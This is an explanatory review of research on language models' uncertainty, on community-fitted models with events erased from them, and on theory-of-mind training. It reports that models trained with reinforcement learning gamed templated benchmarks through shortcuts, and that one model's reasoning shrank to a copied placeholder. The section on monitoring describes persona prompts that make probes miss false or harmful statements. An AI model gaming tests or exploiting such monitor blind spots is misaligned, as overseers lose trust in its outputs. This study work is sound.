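Counting phrases is also crude, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their English list includes "unknown", so a sentence about an unknown painter could count as doubt, and the count would miss a reply that rejected a false premise without using a listed phrase. Even phrases that do express doubt may be a poor guide to what a model has learned. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) found that models' use of such phrases was limited and not robust.

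Modern models too can claim ignorance because of the form of a question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes models choosing "Unknown" merely because it was among the options. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose that word at a rate within 6.2 percentage points of the rate for "Unknown".

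### The same test in English and Japanese

Chen and colleagues repeated both measurements on seven existing models that had not been post-trained. Four are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, and three are Japanese models from the company rinna.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, fabricated ÷ real | Doubt, familiar questions | Doubt, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
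| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

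The internal signal appears in six of the eight models. In the other two, the smaller Japanese models, the fabricated events were less surprising than the real ones, though neither difference is statistically significant. No model expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL expressed more, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

These tests of stated doubt are small. The English models answered 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese models answered five of each, so 0.7% in the Japanese rows is one answer in 150. The results rule out a large rise in stated doubt but not a modest one. Because the questions were different from the prompts used to measure perplexity, the results also don't show that a model had high perplexity on a particular question and then answered it without hedging.

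Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses doubt. The Japanese results fit this conclusion, since encyclopedia writers rarely hedge and Wikipedia was a large part of those models' training. But the three groups of models also differ in language, size and test questions. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model on texts that differ only in how often the writers hedge.

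### Knowledge or word association

The researchers take the perplexity gap as evidence that the model has learned historical facts. The complete real prompts appear at most once in the corpus, so the model can't simply have memorized them. But their search found the phrase "Huo Qubing marched out from Longxi" 40 times and "conquer the Arab Empire" not at all, so a model that had learned only which words occur together would also show a gap.

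The higher perplexity of the half-fabricated events is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues suggest that a real person creates expectations that the invented deed violates. But the fabricated example also names real people, Taizong and Li Jing. The half-fabricated example differs mainly in that someone presents the art of flying, which would be surprising in almost any chronicle.

Word association can outweigh plausibility even in much larger models. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" and the same sentence ending in "explorer". Only the second is possible, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. On such pairs, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. In a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters,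 neither size nor further training raised performance above chance.

A model's internal activity can also contain information about its own ignorance that perplexity doesn't capture. Ahdritz and colleagues looked for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. They took words that a 7-billion-parameter model predicted with low confidence and used the probe to predict whether a larger model would be confident about them. If the larger model was confident, the smaller one probably lacked knowledge. If neither was confident, the text itself was probably unpredictable.

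The probe had an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The small model's own uncertainty had an AUC of only 0.54, partly because the researchers had chosen words on which that uncertainty was nearly constant. A similar probe might separate missing historical knowledge from odd phrasing in the Classical Chinese model, but it would require a larger Classical Chinese model for comparison.

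### Recognizing a question that has no answer

A similar gap appears in chat models given unanswerable questions. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested models on mathematics and programming questions that break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes answered 0. Yet in 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the internal activity separated impossible questions from answerable ones before the model had written a word, with an average AUC of 0.94. The average was about 0.98 in six base models, so the signal doesn't depend on post-training.

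Du and Hu call this a routing failure, meaning that the signal exists but doesn't reach whatever makes a model decline. They found that the signal has almost no overlap with the direction that drives refusals of harmful requests. That alone is weak evidence, since a question about an undefined cotangent has little in common with a harmful request. More convincingly, adding the signal while Mistral-7B was answering made it treat more valid questions as invalid, and subtracting it had the reverse effect. The changes were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those from random directions.

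Three other models responded less consistently. The effect was also weaker for questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, which is closer to the case of a missing viewpoint. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a similar method. It carried over to new sets of questions better than competing methods did, and it could also make a model abstain from answering.

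Models can register that a problem is unanswerable without saying so, even when told to admit ignorance. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with flaws such as missing information, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. On one set of problems, the models correctly did so between 17% and 54% of the time. By the end of the reasoning, probes could usually distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones with more than 80% accuracy. The models could often explain what was wrong with a problem when the researchers interrupted the reasoning to ask, but the request itself revealed that the problem was unanswerable.

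An internal signal that something is wrong with a question doesn't show that the answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems. Probes detected the errors almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting which errors would make the final answer wrong. Similarly, the Classical Chinese model registers the text about Su Shi's art of flying as unusual, but this doesn't show that the model represents its own ignorance.

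### Whether admitting ignorance takes training

Chen and colleagues conclude that admitting ignorance doesn't emerge from language modeling and requires explicit training. Their experiment can't establish this, because it doesn't include a model trained to admit ignorance. The largest model has 1.56 billion parameters, so the claim that larger ones would behave the same is an extrapolation. Some of their sample prompts also encourage made-up answers. Given "The population of Mars is approximately", GPT-2 XL supplied 6.6 billion, but a number normally follows those words. A fairer test, which would require no training, would first show the model several exchanges in which someone admits not knowing.

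The best support for their view comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). It found that Google's Gemma 2 base models have one internal feature that responds to familiar names and another that responds to unfamiliar ones, such as a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Google had trained the chat versions to decline some questions. When the researchers strengthened the unfamiliarity feature in the smaller chat version, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar people, films, songs and cities. Removing the feature greatly reduced its refusals. The signal evidently came from pretraining, and post-training taught the model to decline in response to it.

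But post-training can also weaken the habit of declining to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, compared a Llama 3.1 base model with versions saved after successive post-training stages. Supervised fine-tuning, followed by training on preference data (comparisons that mark one answer as better than another), made the model decline most kinds of unanswerable question more often. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then made it decline them less often. When a question left out necessary details, supervised fine-tuning made the model decline much less often than the base model, which must therefore have already declined some of these questions. The size of that drop is uncertain, because a language model judged the replies and the researchers had checked its judgments only on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

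A base model's answers can also show uncertainty without any words of doubt. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that when many answers to a question are sampled and grouped by meaning, their spread is a good guide to how likely a base model is to be right. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically damages this calibration, although other training methods reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Chen and colleagues had 30 or more answers to each question but only counted phrases in them. Checking whether the answers to unfamiliar questions disagreed more would show whether their models showed uncertainty in this way.

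## Models that speak for a community about events they do not know

The Classical Chinese model wrote fluently about invented events, but there were no real reactions to compare its text with. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) used real events. They fitted language models to online communities, suppressed what the models had learned about a particular event, and compared the models' reactions to it with what the communities had written.

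One pair of opposing communities is Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, and the other is conservative and liberal Twitter users during the 2024 US election. The events are the Russian bombing of a theater sheltering civilians in Mariupol in March 2022, the massacre of civilians in Bucha that came to light in April 2022 after Russian troops withdrew, and the September 2024 debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

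### Fitting a model and suppressing an event

The simpler way to fit a model to a community is to give it a role, with an instruction such as "You are a Russian military blogger analyzing events from a pro-Russian perspective". Supervised fine-tuning on posts the community wrote before the event takes more resources. For the debate, it used more than 6,000 posts from each side.

To suppress an event, Gerard and colleagues adapted a method that Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, developed for locating concepts inside a model. They ran 100 texts about the event and 100 about related events through the model, averaged its internal activity over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that marks a text as being about that event in particular. They then found the attention heads (components that carry information between the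 words of a text) whose output pointed most nearly in that direction, and turned them down. In layer $l$, the model's running representation $r$ of the text becomes

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + s\sum_{h \in M} a_{l,h} + \sum_{h \notin M} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Here $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$, $M$ is the set of selected heads, and $m_l$ comes from the multilayer perceptron. Normally $s$ is 1. Gerard and colleagues describe deletion as setting $s$ to 0, but used 0.01 in their checks.

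Those checks suggest that the suppression worked for Bucha. The model's accuracy at filling in blanks about the massacre fell from 92.3% to 1.3%, while its accuracy on unrelated facts was 98%. The rate at which it named the town from a description of the massacre fell from 87.6% to 3.2%, and on trickier indirect questions the rate fell from 91.8% to 4.8%. When the researchers asked what happened in Bucha in 2022, the model again didn't admit ignorance and instead described an Austrian town with a medieval castle.

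### How close the reactions came

Expert readers grouped the communities' posts by how the writers dealt with evidence. Gerard and colleagues call these groups epistemic frames. Of the Russian posts about Bucha, 66.5% dismissed the massacre as staged and 28.6% relied on official denials or a supposed lack of proof. Ukrainian posts most often described the visible evidence (43%), condemned the Russians as evil (26%) or called for support from allies (22%). GPT-4 labeled most of the posts, and a smaller model labeled the fitted models' answers, agreeing fairly well with human experts.

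The prompts left out identifying details. For Bucha, the model read only that Western media were reporting alleged crimes by Russian troops in a Ukrainian town. If $p_i$ is the share of the community's posts in frame $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the model's answers, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

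Zero is a perfect match, and 1 means that the two have no frame in common.

| Community and event | Facts kept | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Fitted to the other side | Not fitted | One label every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, Bucha | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Ukrainian, Bucha | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Russian, Mariupol | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
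| Ukrainian, Mariupol | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Conservative, debate | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Liberal, debate | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

(In every column except the first and last, the researchers had suppressed the event. The last column is not an experiment. It gives the score that the formula assigns to a model that always used the community's most common label.)

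Suppressing the event made little difference. Fitted models stayed close to their communities, while unfitted models and models fitted to the opposing side did much worse. The fitted models were also more consistent. Gerard and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how much the frames varied. For the Ukrainian community and Bucha, the variation averaged 0.65 bits for the fitted model and 1.57 for the unfitted one. A prompt for which four of the five answers share a frame scores 0.72.

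If this result holds, a model can learn how a community judges evidence and apply that to an event it has no information about. A model could use the fishermen's reactions to other news to predict what they would think of a new harbour tax. That would matter to social scientists who use fitted models to simulate communities or survey respondents. It would also mean that a community's biases can remain in a model after the facts they were attached to are gone.

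The last column of the table shows that the test is easier in some cases than in others. A model that called everything staged would score 0.19 for the Russian bloggers on Bucha, not much worse than the prompted model's 0.15. The Ukrainian result is stronger evidence because the community's reactions varied more, so no single answer would score nearly as well as the prompted model.

### Leftover knowledge or copied tone

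The model may have kept more than the checks detected. Su and colleagues' method does not change the multilayer perceptrons, which earlier research they cite found to serve as memories. Other ways of making models forget also tend to leave traces. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) tested methods that alter a model's weights and found that probes could still identify the supposedly forgotten texts from the model's internal activity. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often reconstruct it from related knowledge.

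The checks also mostly tested for facts about Bucha, such as the town's name, rather than how Russians had reacted to the massacre. A model could lose the name and still link reports of Russian atrocities with claims that they were staged. One Russian post called Bucha another fake "in the style of the White Helmets", a reference to rescue workers in Syria whom Russian media had accused of staging attacks. A model therefore had plenty of chances to learn this reaction from earlier events.

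The debate may be a better test because it doesn't depend on deletion. Gerard and colleagues' main results for Bucha match those they list for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. According to NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK*, the model's pretraining text ends in December 2023, nine months before the debate. If the researchers also used this model for the debate, its prompted versions scored 0.11 and 0.08 on an event that was absent from its pretraining text.

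But much of the reaction to the debate was predictable too. The most common conservative complaint was that the moderators were biased, which Trump's supporters had also said of earlier debates. A newer argument, in 11% of conservative posts, was that Harris had become the nominee without winning any primary votes. A model that never made this argument but otherwise matched the community perfectly would score about 0.06. So we can't tell from the prompted model's score of 0.11 whether it produced the one reaction that depended on events after its training.

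The other rival explanation is that the models copied the community's tone without exercising anything like its judgment. The labeling instructions define the frames partly by key words, such as "fake", "staged" and "provocation", so an answer could get the right label from its vocabulary alone. Gerard and colleagues expected that a short prompt would fail to reproduce the community's pattern if the models were only mimicking, but a model that has read many pro-Russian posts during pretraining can imitate them when prompted. The result for the model fitted to the opposing side, Ukrainian bloggers, is also hard to explain. Their views should fit neither Russian frame, and if all of that model's answers had fallen outside both, its divergence would have been 0.86. It was 0.29, lower than the unfitted model's 0.46. Some of the match may therefore come from a combative style that both sides share,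 or from labeling errors.

A fairer test of judgment would compare reactions one event at a time. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) did this with 207 Reddit communities and 2,166 news articles from the first year of the Covid pandemic. When the prompt named the community, Gemini 3.1 Pro became much better at predicting which communities were more negative overall. But its success rate in predicting whether a community would react positively or negatively to a particular article rose only from 59% to 63%. Naming the community didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

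A model can be sarcastic as often as a community is and still misjudge the community's tone on particular articles. Without any information about the community, 37% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments were sarcastic, compared with 22% of real ones. After the researchers described the community and had the model reason step by step, its share fell to 22%. Yet its comments matched the tone of real reactions to the same article only 31% of the time, down from 36%. Gerard and colleagues' divergence pools the answers to all prompts about an event, so by that measure the model would have improved.

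### What a one-sentence instruction changes inside a model

Prompted models did nearly as well as fine-tuned ones, and *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers found that telling a model to adopt a viewpoint changes how it relates concepts to one another internally. They tested eight chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used the instructions "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and compared these with no instruction and an instruction to respond as a helpful assistant.

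Under each instruction, they put about 10,000 common English words into short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. This gives a vector $\mathbf{h}(w)$ for each word $w$. They then built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, from ten pairs of opposite words each:

$$\mathbf{a}_f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\bigl(\mathbf{h}(\text{pos}_{f,j}) - \mathbf{h}(\text{neg}_{f,j})\bigr)$$

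The cosine of the angle between two axes measures how closely the model associates them. The cosine is 1 if the axes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Without an instruction, the cosine between the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes in Llama 3.1 8B was near zero. The liberal end pointed toward "good" under the liberal instruction (0.39), and the conservative end pointed toward "good" under the conservative instruction (0.47). The instructions also changed less obvious associations. The liberal instruction linked "collective" with "strong" and "successful", while the conservative one left "collective" almost unrelated to either word and linked "hard" with "good".

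To test whether these changes resemble real partisan thinking, Kozlowski and colleagues trained word2vec models, which are much simpler and represent each word by the words that appear near it. They trained one set on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones, with 69 million tokens for each side. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the conservative cosine from the liberal one. The differences in each prompted chat model correlated with those in the word2vec models at 0.64 on average, and with those in the other chat models at 0.84.

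A correlation of 0.64 means that partisan text accounts for about 41% of the variation in the differences. That is a lot for such a crude comparison, though the researchers chose the word2vec settings after trying several. They provisionally conclude that the instruction produces internal relations like those a model would have if it were trained only on that side's writing.

The new relations also affect what the model does. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed the model's internal activity along one axis while it rated words on another. When the liberal instruction brought two axes closer together than the conservative instruction did, pushing along the first axis had a larger effect on ratings along the second (a correlation of 0.69).

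If the same thing happens when a model plays a Russian blogger, it could help explain Gerard and colleagues' results. A model with no information about Bucha would still associate Western media with deception, and that association could be enough to produce the usual reaction. Neither paper tests this explanation.

### Consequences for monitoring

Developers hope to use probes to detect lies or harmful intentions. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial examples, without assigning the model a viewpoint. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes remained accurate on ordinary statements when the model was told to adopt either of two political viewpoints, although the accuracy of one kind of truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative instruction.

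On controversial statements, the probes' readings depended on the instruction. Without one, the main truth probe gave factual claims popular with liberals a median probability of 86% of being true. The liberal instruction raised this to 98%, and the conservative one lowered it to well below 50%. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, such as owning a gun, the median probability of being acceptable was 3% to 21% under the liberal instruction and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe. A monitor built for a model's usual role could therefore miss a false or harmful statement when the model speaks from a viewpoint that accepts it.

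This doesn't show that a prompt changes what a model treats as true. The researchers read the probes at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, so the probes may partly have picked up what the model was about to say in its role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) took readings at the end of each statement instead and found much less change. The study had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested them on errors of the period, such as the belief that an invisible aether carries light. Prompting changed what the models said but hardly changed the truth readings.

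Fine-tuning on examples of the character moved the readings by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When challenged, these models maintained the false belief only 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised that to 62% and moved the readings by 0.12. The two papers may be compatible, since Sturgeon and colleagues used beliefs that science has shown to be false, and Kozlowski and colleagues' probes also remained mostly accurate on uncontroversial facts. Nobody has yet taken the same readings on both kinds of statement.

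### Viewpoints the models had already read

Gerard and colleagues and Kozlowski and colleagues both used communities whose viewpoints are common in pretraining text, even when the events were new to the model. That text includes a great deal by and about American conservatives, so the words "conservative Republican" are enough to elicit associations the model has already learned. Naming an unfamiliar group would elicit far fewer. Gerard and colleagues plan to extend their method to medicine, law and science, but those fields are also well documented.

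A vintage model would allow a stricter test. Researchers could take a few early writings from a political movement founded after 1930 and check that talkie's corpus contains nothing similar. They could then give talkie the writings and ask how the movement would react to several later events. They could score each answer against what members wrote, and measure whether the early writings changed talkie's associations in the same direction as training on the movement's texts changes a word2vec model's.

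## Training models to track what other people believe

To speak for a community, a model needs either a description that calls up something it has already learned or a large number of the community's posts. People can often work out what someone believes from much less, such as what that person has seen and heard. Psychologists call this theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do. A model that learned this as a general skill might not need examples of every viewpoint it had to represent. In 2025 two research groups tried to teach models this skill with reinforcement learning and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

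### False-belief tests

Ben puts his keys in a drawer and leaves the kitchen. While he is out, Anna moves the keys to a jar. Where does Ben think the keys are? He thinks they are in the drawer, because he didn't see Anna move them. The question is first-order because it is about what one person believes. Someone who answers "in the jar" has given the keys' actual location instead of Ben's belief.

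Now suppose Ben saw Anna through the window, and she didn't notice him. Ben thinks the keys are in the jar, but Anna thinks he believes they are in the drawer. A question about what Anna thinks Ben believes is second-order, because it asks about one person's belief about another's belief. A fourth-order question involves a chain of four people's beliefs.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid test. The belief must differ from the test-taker's own, and the test-taker should not be able to succeed by an easier process. The second condition is hard to meet. A model could answer the question about the first story with the rule "say where the keys were when Ben left". In the second story, this rule still gives the right answer about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, but the wrong answer about what Ben thinks.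 If nobody in the test stories looked through a window, a model using this rule would appear to track beliefs.

These tests cover only part of perspective-taking, because the story contains all the information needed to work out each belief. Identifying which fishermen had heard about a new harbour tax would not be enough to infer whether they objected to it.

Researchers have argued for years about what language models' scores on false-belief tests mean. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, using stories written so that the model could not have memorized them. But Ullman showed that models could fail after simple changes that removed the false belief. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If the bag were transparent, the person would see the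 popcorn, but a model that had learned only the usual pattern would still answer that the person believes the bag contains chocolate. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models with downloadable weights and, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), found that larger models were more sensitive to what characters know.

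### Seven training mixtures

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on three datasets. Hi-ToM has template stories in which characters enter a room, move an object and leave, with questions up to fourth order and 15 possible answers to each. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so some miss what others say, and its training questions have two possible answers. ExploreToM has stories that a search program made to be difficult for language models. They trained a separate model on each of the seven possible combinations of one or more datasets, using 900 questions per dataset.

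The model wrote eight responses to each question, marking off its reasoning from its answer. Let $f$ be 1 if a response followed this format and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer was correct. The reward was

$$R = f\,(0.1 + c)$$

so a correct answer in the right format earned 1.1, a wrong one 0.1, and anything in the wrong format nothing. Training then made responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward ignored what the reasoning said, and also how sure the model claimed to be, which other experiments have rewarded.

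| Test | Untrained | Trained | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 44.4% | 79.3% | Trained on, except fourth-order questions |
| FANToM, two choices | 27.0% | 91.9% | Trained on |
| ExploreToM | 60.5% | 82.1% | Trained on |
| OpenToM | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% | Held-out dataset |
| FANToM, lists | 43.0% | 40.9–45.9% | Held-out task format |

(The untrained score is the better of two, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The first three trained scores are averages over the four models whose training included that dataset. The last two are ranges over all seven models.)

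The gains on the datasets the models were trained on were 35, 65 and 22 percentage points. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories, the best model gained 2.6 points. That test had only 600 questions, so a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

The list questions are more revealing because they use the same kind of conversation as the two-choice questions. They ask the model to name everyone who knows a fact or could answer a question. The model trained only on FANToM got 91.5% of the two-choice questions right. It got 40.9% of the list questions right, slightly fewer than before training. If it had learned to keep track of who heard what, it should have improved on both.

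Training on one dataset sometimes lowered the score on another. The largest drop was on FANToM's two-choice questions, where the model trained only on ExploreToM scored 14.5%, down from 27% before training. Both scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the untrained model was already choosing the wrong option systematically. Its low starting score also makes the rise to 92% less impressive, because a model that simply learned to pick the other option each time would have gone from 27% to 73%.

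### When harder questions become easier

The strongest evidence that the model had learned a shortcut comes from Hi-ToM. Sarangi and Salam trained further models on questions of particular orders and tested them on all four orders.

| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First-order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
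| Fourth-order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First- to third-order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The untrained model generally does worse as the chain of beliefs gets longer. After training on the first three orders, it does better as the chain gets longer and scores highest on fourth-order questions, which it never saw in training. Someone who could work out what Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Carla thinks that David thinks should find it easy to say what Anna thinks. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model was exploiting a pattern in the templates that becomes more reliable at higher orders.

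They didn't identify the pattern, but Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) did in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. The rule is to answer with the object's location at the moment one particular character in the chain leaves the room. This gives the right answer to 95% of Hi-ToM's questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. It works because Hi-ToM's characters usually leave one at a time, in view of those who stay, much as Ben does in the story without the window.

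Zhong and colleagues found the rule partly because their own model had also become better at higher-order questions. To look for other shortcuts, they showed a language model a sample of questions with answers, asked it to suggest some, and turned each suggestion into a short program. They counted a program as a shortcut if its accuracy on separate questions was at least 20 percentage points above that of guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, predicted the right answer.

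Four of the eight datasets they examined failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam trained on. In ExploreToM, naming the only or most prominent room correctly answers nearly every question about rooms, and naming the last container mentioned correctly answers 72% of the questions about containers. Together, the two rules give the right answer 87% of the time, more than any of Sarangi and Salam's models scored on their sample of the dataset. In some of FANToM's two-choice questions, one option is that the text "does not provide" the information, and that option is always wrong.

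### The case for transfer

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported much better results in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, three months before Sarangi and Salam. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions in the style of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, with a similar reward. The standard 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on fourth-order questions, which were again held out, rose from 29% to 83%. A version built to read longer texts reached 94.5%. The standard model's accuracy also rose from 45% to 75% on ExploreToM stories that a language model had rewritten with scenery and atmosphere, and from 55% to 74% on ToMi, a dataset it had not trained on.

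But Lu and colleagues doubted that the gains in accuracy required reasoning about beliefs. In the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, the written reasoning nearly disappeared as accuracy rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its score on Hi-ToM almost doubled, from 41% to 79%.

In one of their examples, models must say where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks a tomato is. Ella left the room first, when the tomato was in a red envelope, and Gracie and William know of nothing that would have changed her mind, so the correct answer is the red envelope. The smallest model gave that answer, but its reasoning consisted only of the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

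Lu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone, without any reasoning. The standard 7-billion-parameter model then scored 94% on the fourth-order questions, 78% on the rewritten stories and 81% on ToMi, all higher than with reinforcement learning. (The fine-tuned models' scores on school mathematics dropped almost to zero.) If a model can learn to answer such questions without writing any reasoning, high scores are poor evidence that it is working through each character's beliefs.

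The larger models' reasoning did contain useful information, however. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, the reasoning of their best reinforcement-learning model, its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 92%. Accuracy was still 77% when they removed the final sentence of the reasoning, which often reveals the answer. But the rest can reveal it too. In the tomato example, the reasoning gives the red envelope as Ella's belief several times before the conclusion.

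The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found a large improvement on fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, but Sarangi and Salam treated it as a symptom of a shortcut, while Lu and colleagues counted it as generalization. The longer stories changed the wording but kept the events, so a rule about rooms and containers would still work. ToMi, a different dataset, is also about objects moved between containers, and Zhong and colleagues found that two simple rules answer 75% of its questions. Lu and colleagues didn't test on anything as different from the training data as OpenToM or the list questions, where Sarangi and Salam's models failed.

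### Training stories without shortcuts

If the datasets caused the failure, training on better ones should help even a small model. Zhong and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Sarangi and Salam had used. They trained it on OpenToM, one of the four datasets in which they had found no shortcuts, and tested it on two others.

| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuned on answers | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
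|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM (trained on) | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| ToMATO (held out) | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM (held out) | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

Reinforcement learning now improved the scores on both held-out datasets. By contrast, training the same model on ExploreToM lowered its Hi-ToM score from 44% to 35%, which fits Sarangi and Salam's results. So a 7-billion-parameter model can transfer some of what it learns, if it can't use a shortcut to answer its training questions.

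The transfer is small, though. The gain was only 2.9 points on ToMATO, whose questions cover the beliefs, wishes and feelings of people in conversation. ToMATO is the better of the two tests because it passed the check for shortcuts. Training directly on it raised the score to 90%. The nine-point gain on ExploreToM is harder to interpret, because a model could improve by following the objects more carefully without tracking anyone's beliefs.

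Other tests with OpenToM were more encouraging. Zhong and colleagues trained a model on first-order questions only, and its accuracy on second-order ones rose from 46% to 74%. First-order questions remained easier, at 95%, so the inverted pattern from Hi-ToM did not appear. Zhong and colleagues also changed a word or two in each story so that the right answer changed, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On the changed stories, accuracy fell by 8 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 17 for the one fine-tuned on answers. A model that ignored the changed word would have done much worse than either.

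These results also answer part of Lu and colleagues' question. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning but told the model to answer without reasoning, it scored 79% on OpenToM, compared with 89% with reasoning. On ExploreToM, answering without reasoning worked slightly better. Written reasoning therefore seems to help when the questions have no shortcut, but a benchmark with a shortcut can hide this benefit. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their check may have missed some shortcuts in the datasets that passed it.

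*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used fewer but more varied questions. Experts wrote 800 difficult ones about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal speech. Human experts got nearly 90% of them right, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored below 61%. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 of the questions, then tested the models on six outside benchmarks.

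The larger model's average over the six rose from 61% to 76%, but the gains were uneven. Its score rose from 62% to 97% on SimpleToM, which tests whether a model uses what a character knows to predict what the character will do. GPT-5 scored 74% on the same test. The larger model's score on Hi-ToM rose from 55% to 71%. It gained only 4 points, to 51%, on questions about white lies, and barely changed on questions about everyday social situations.

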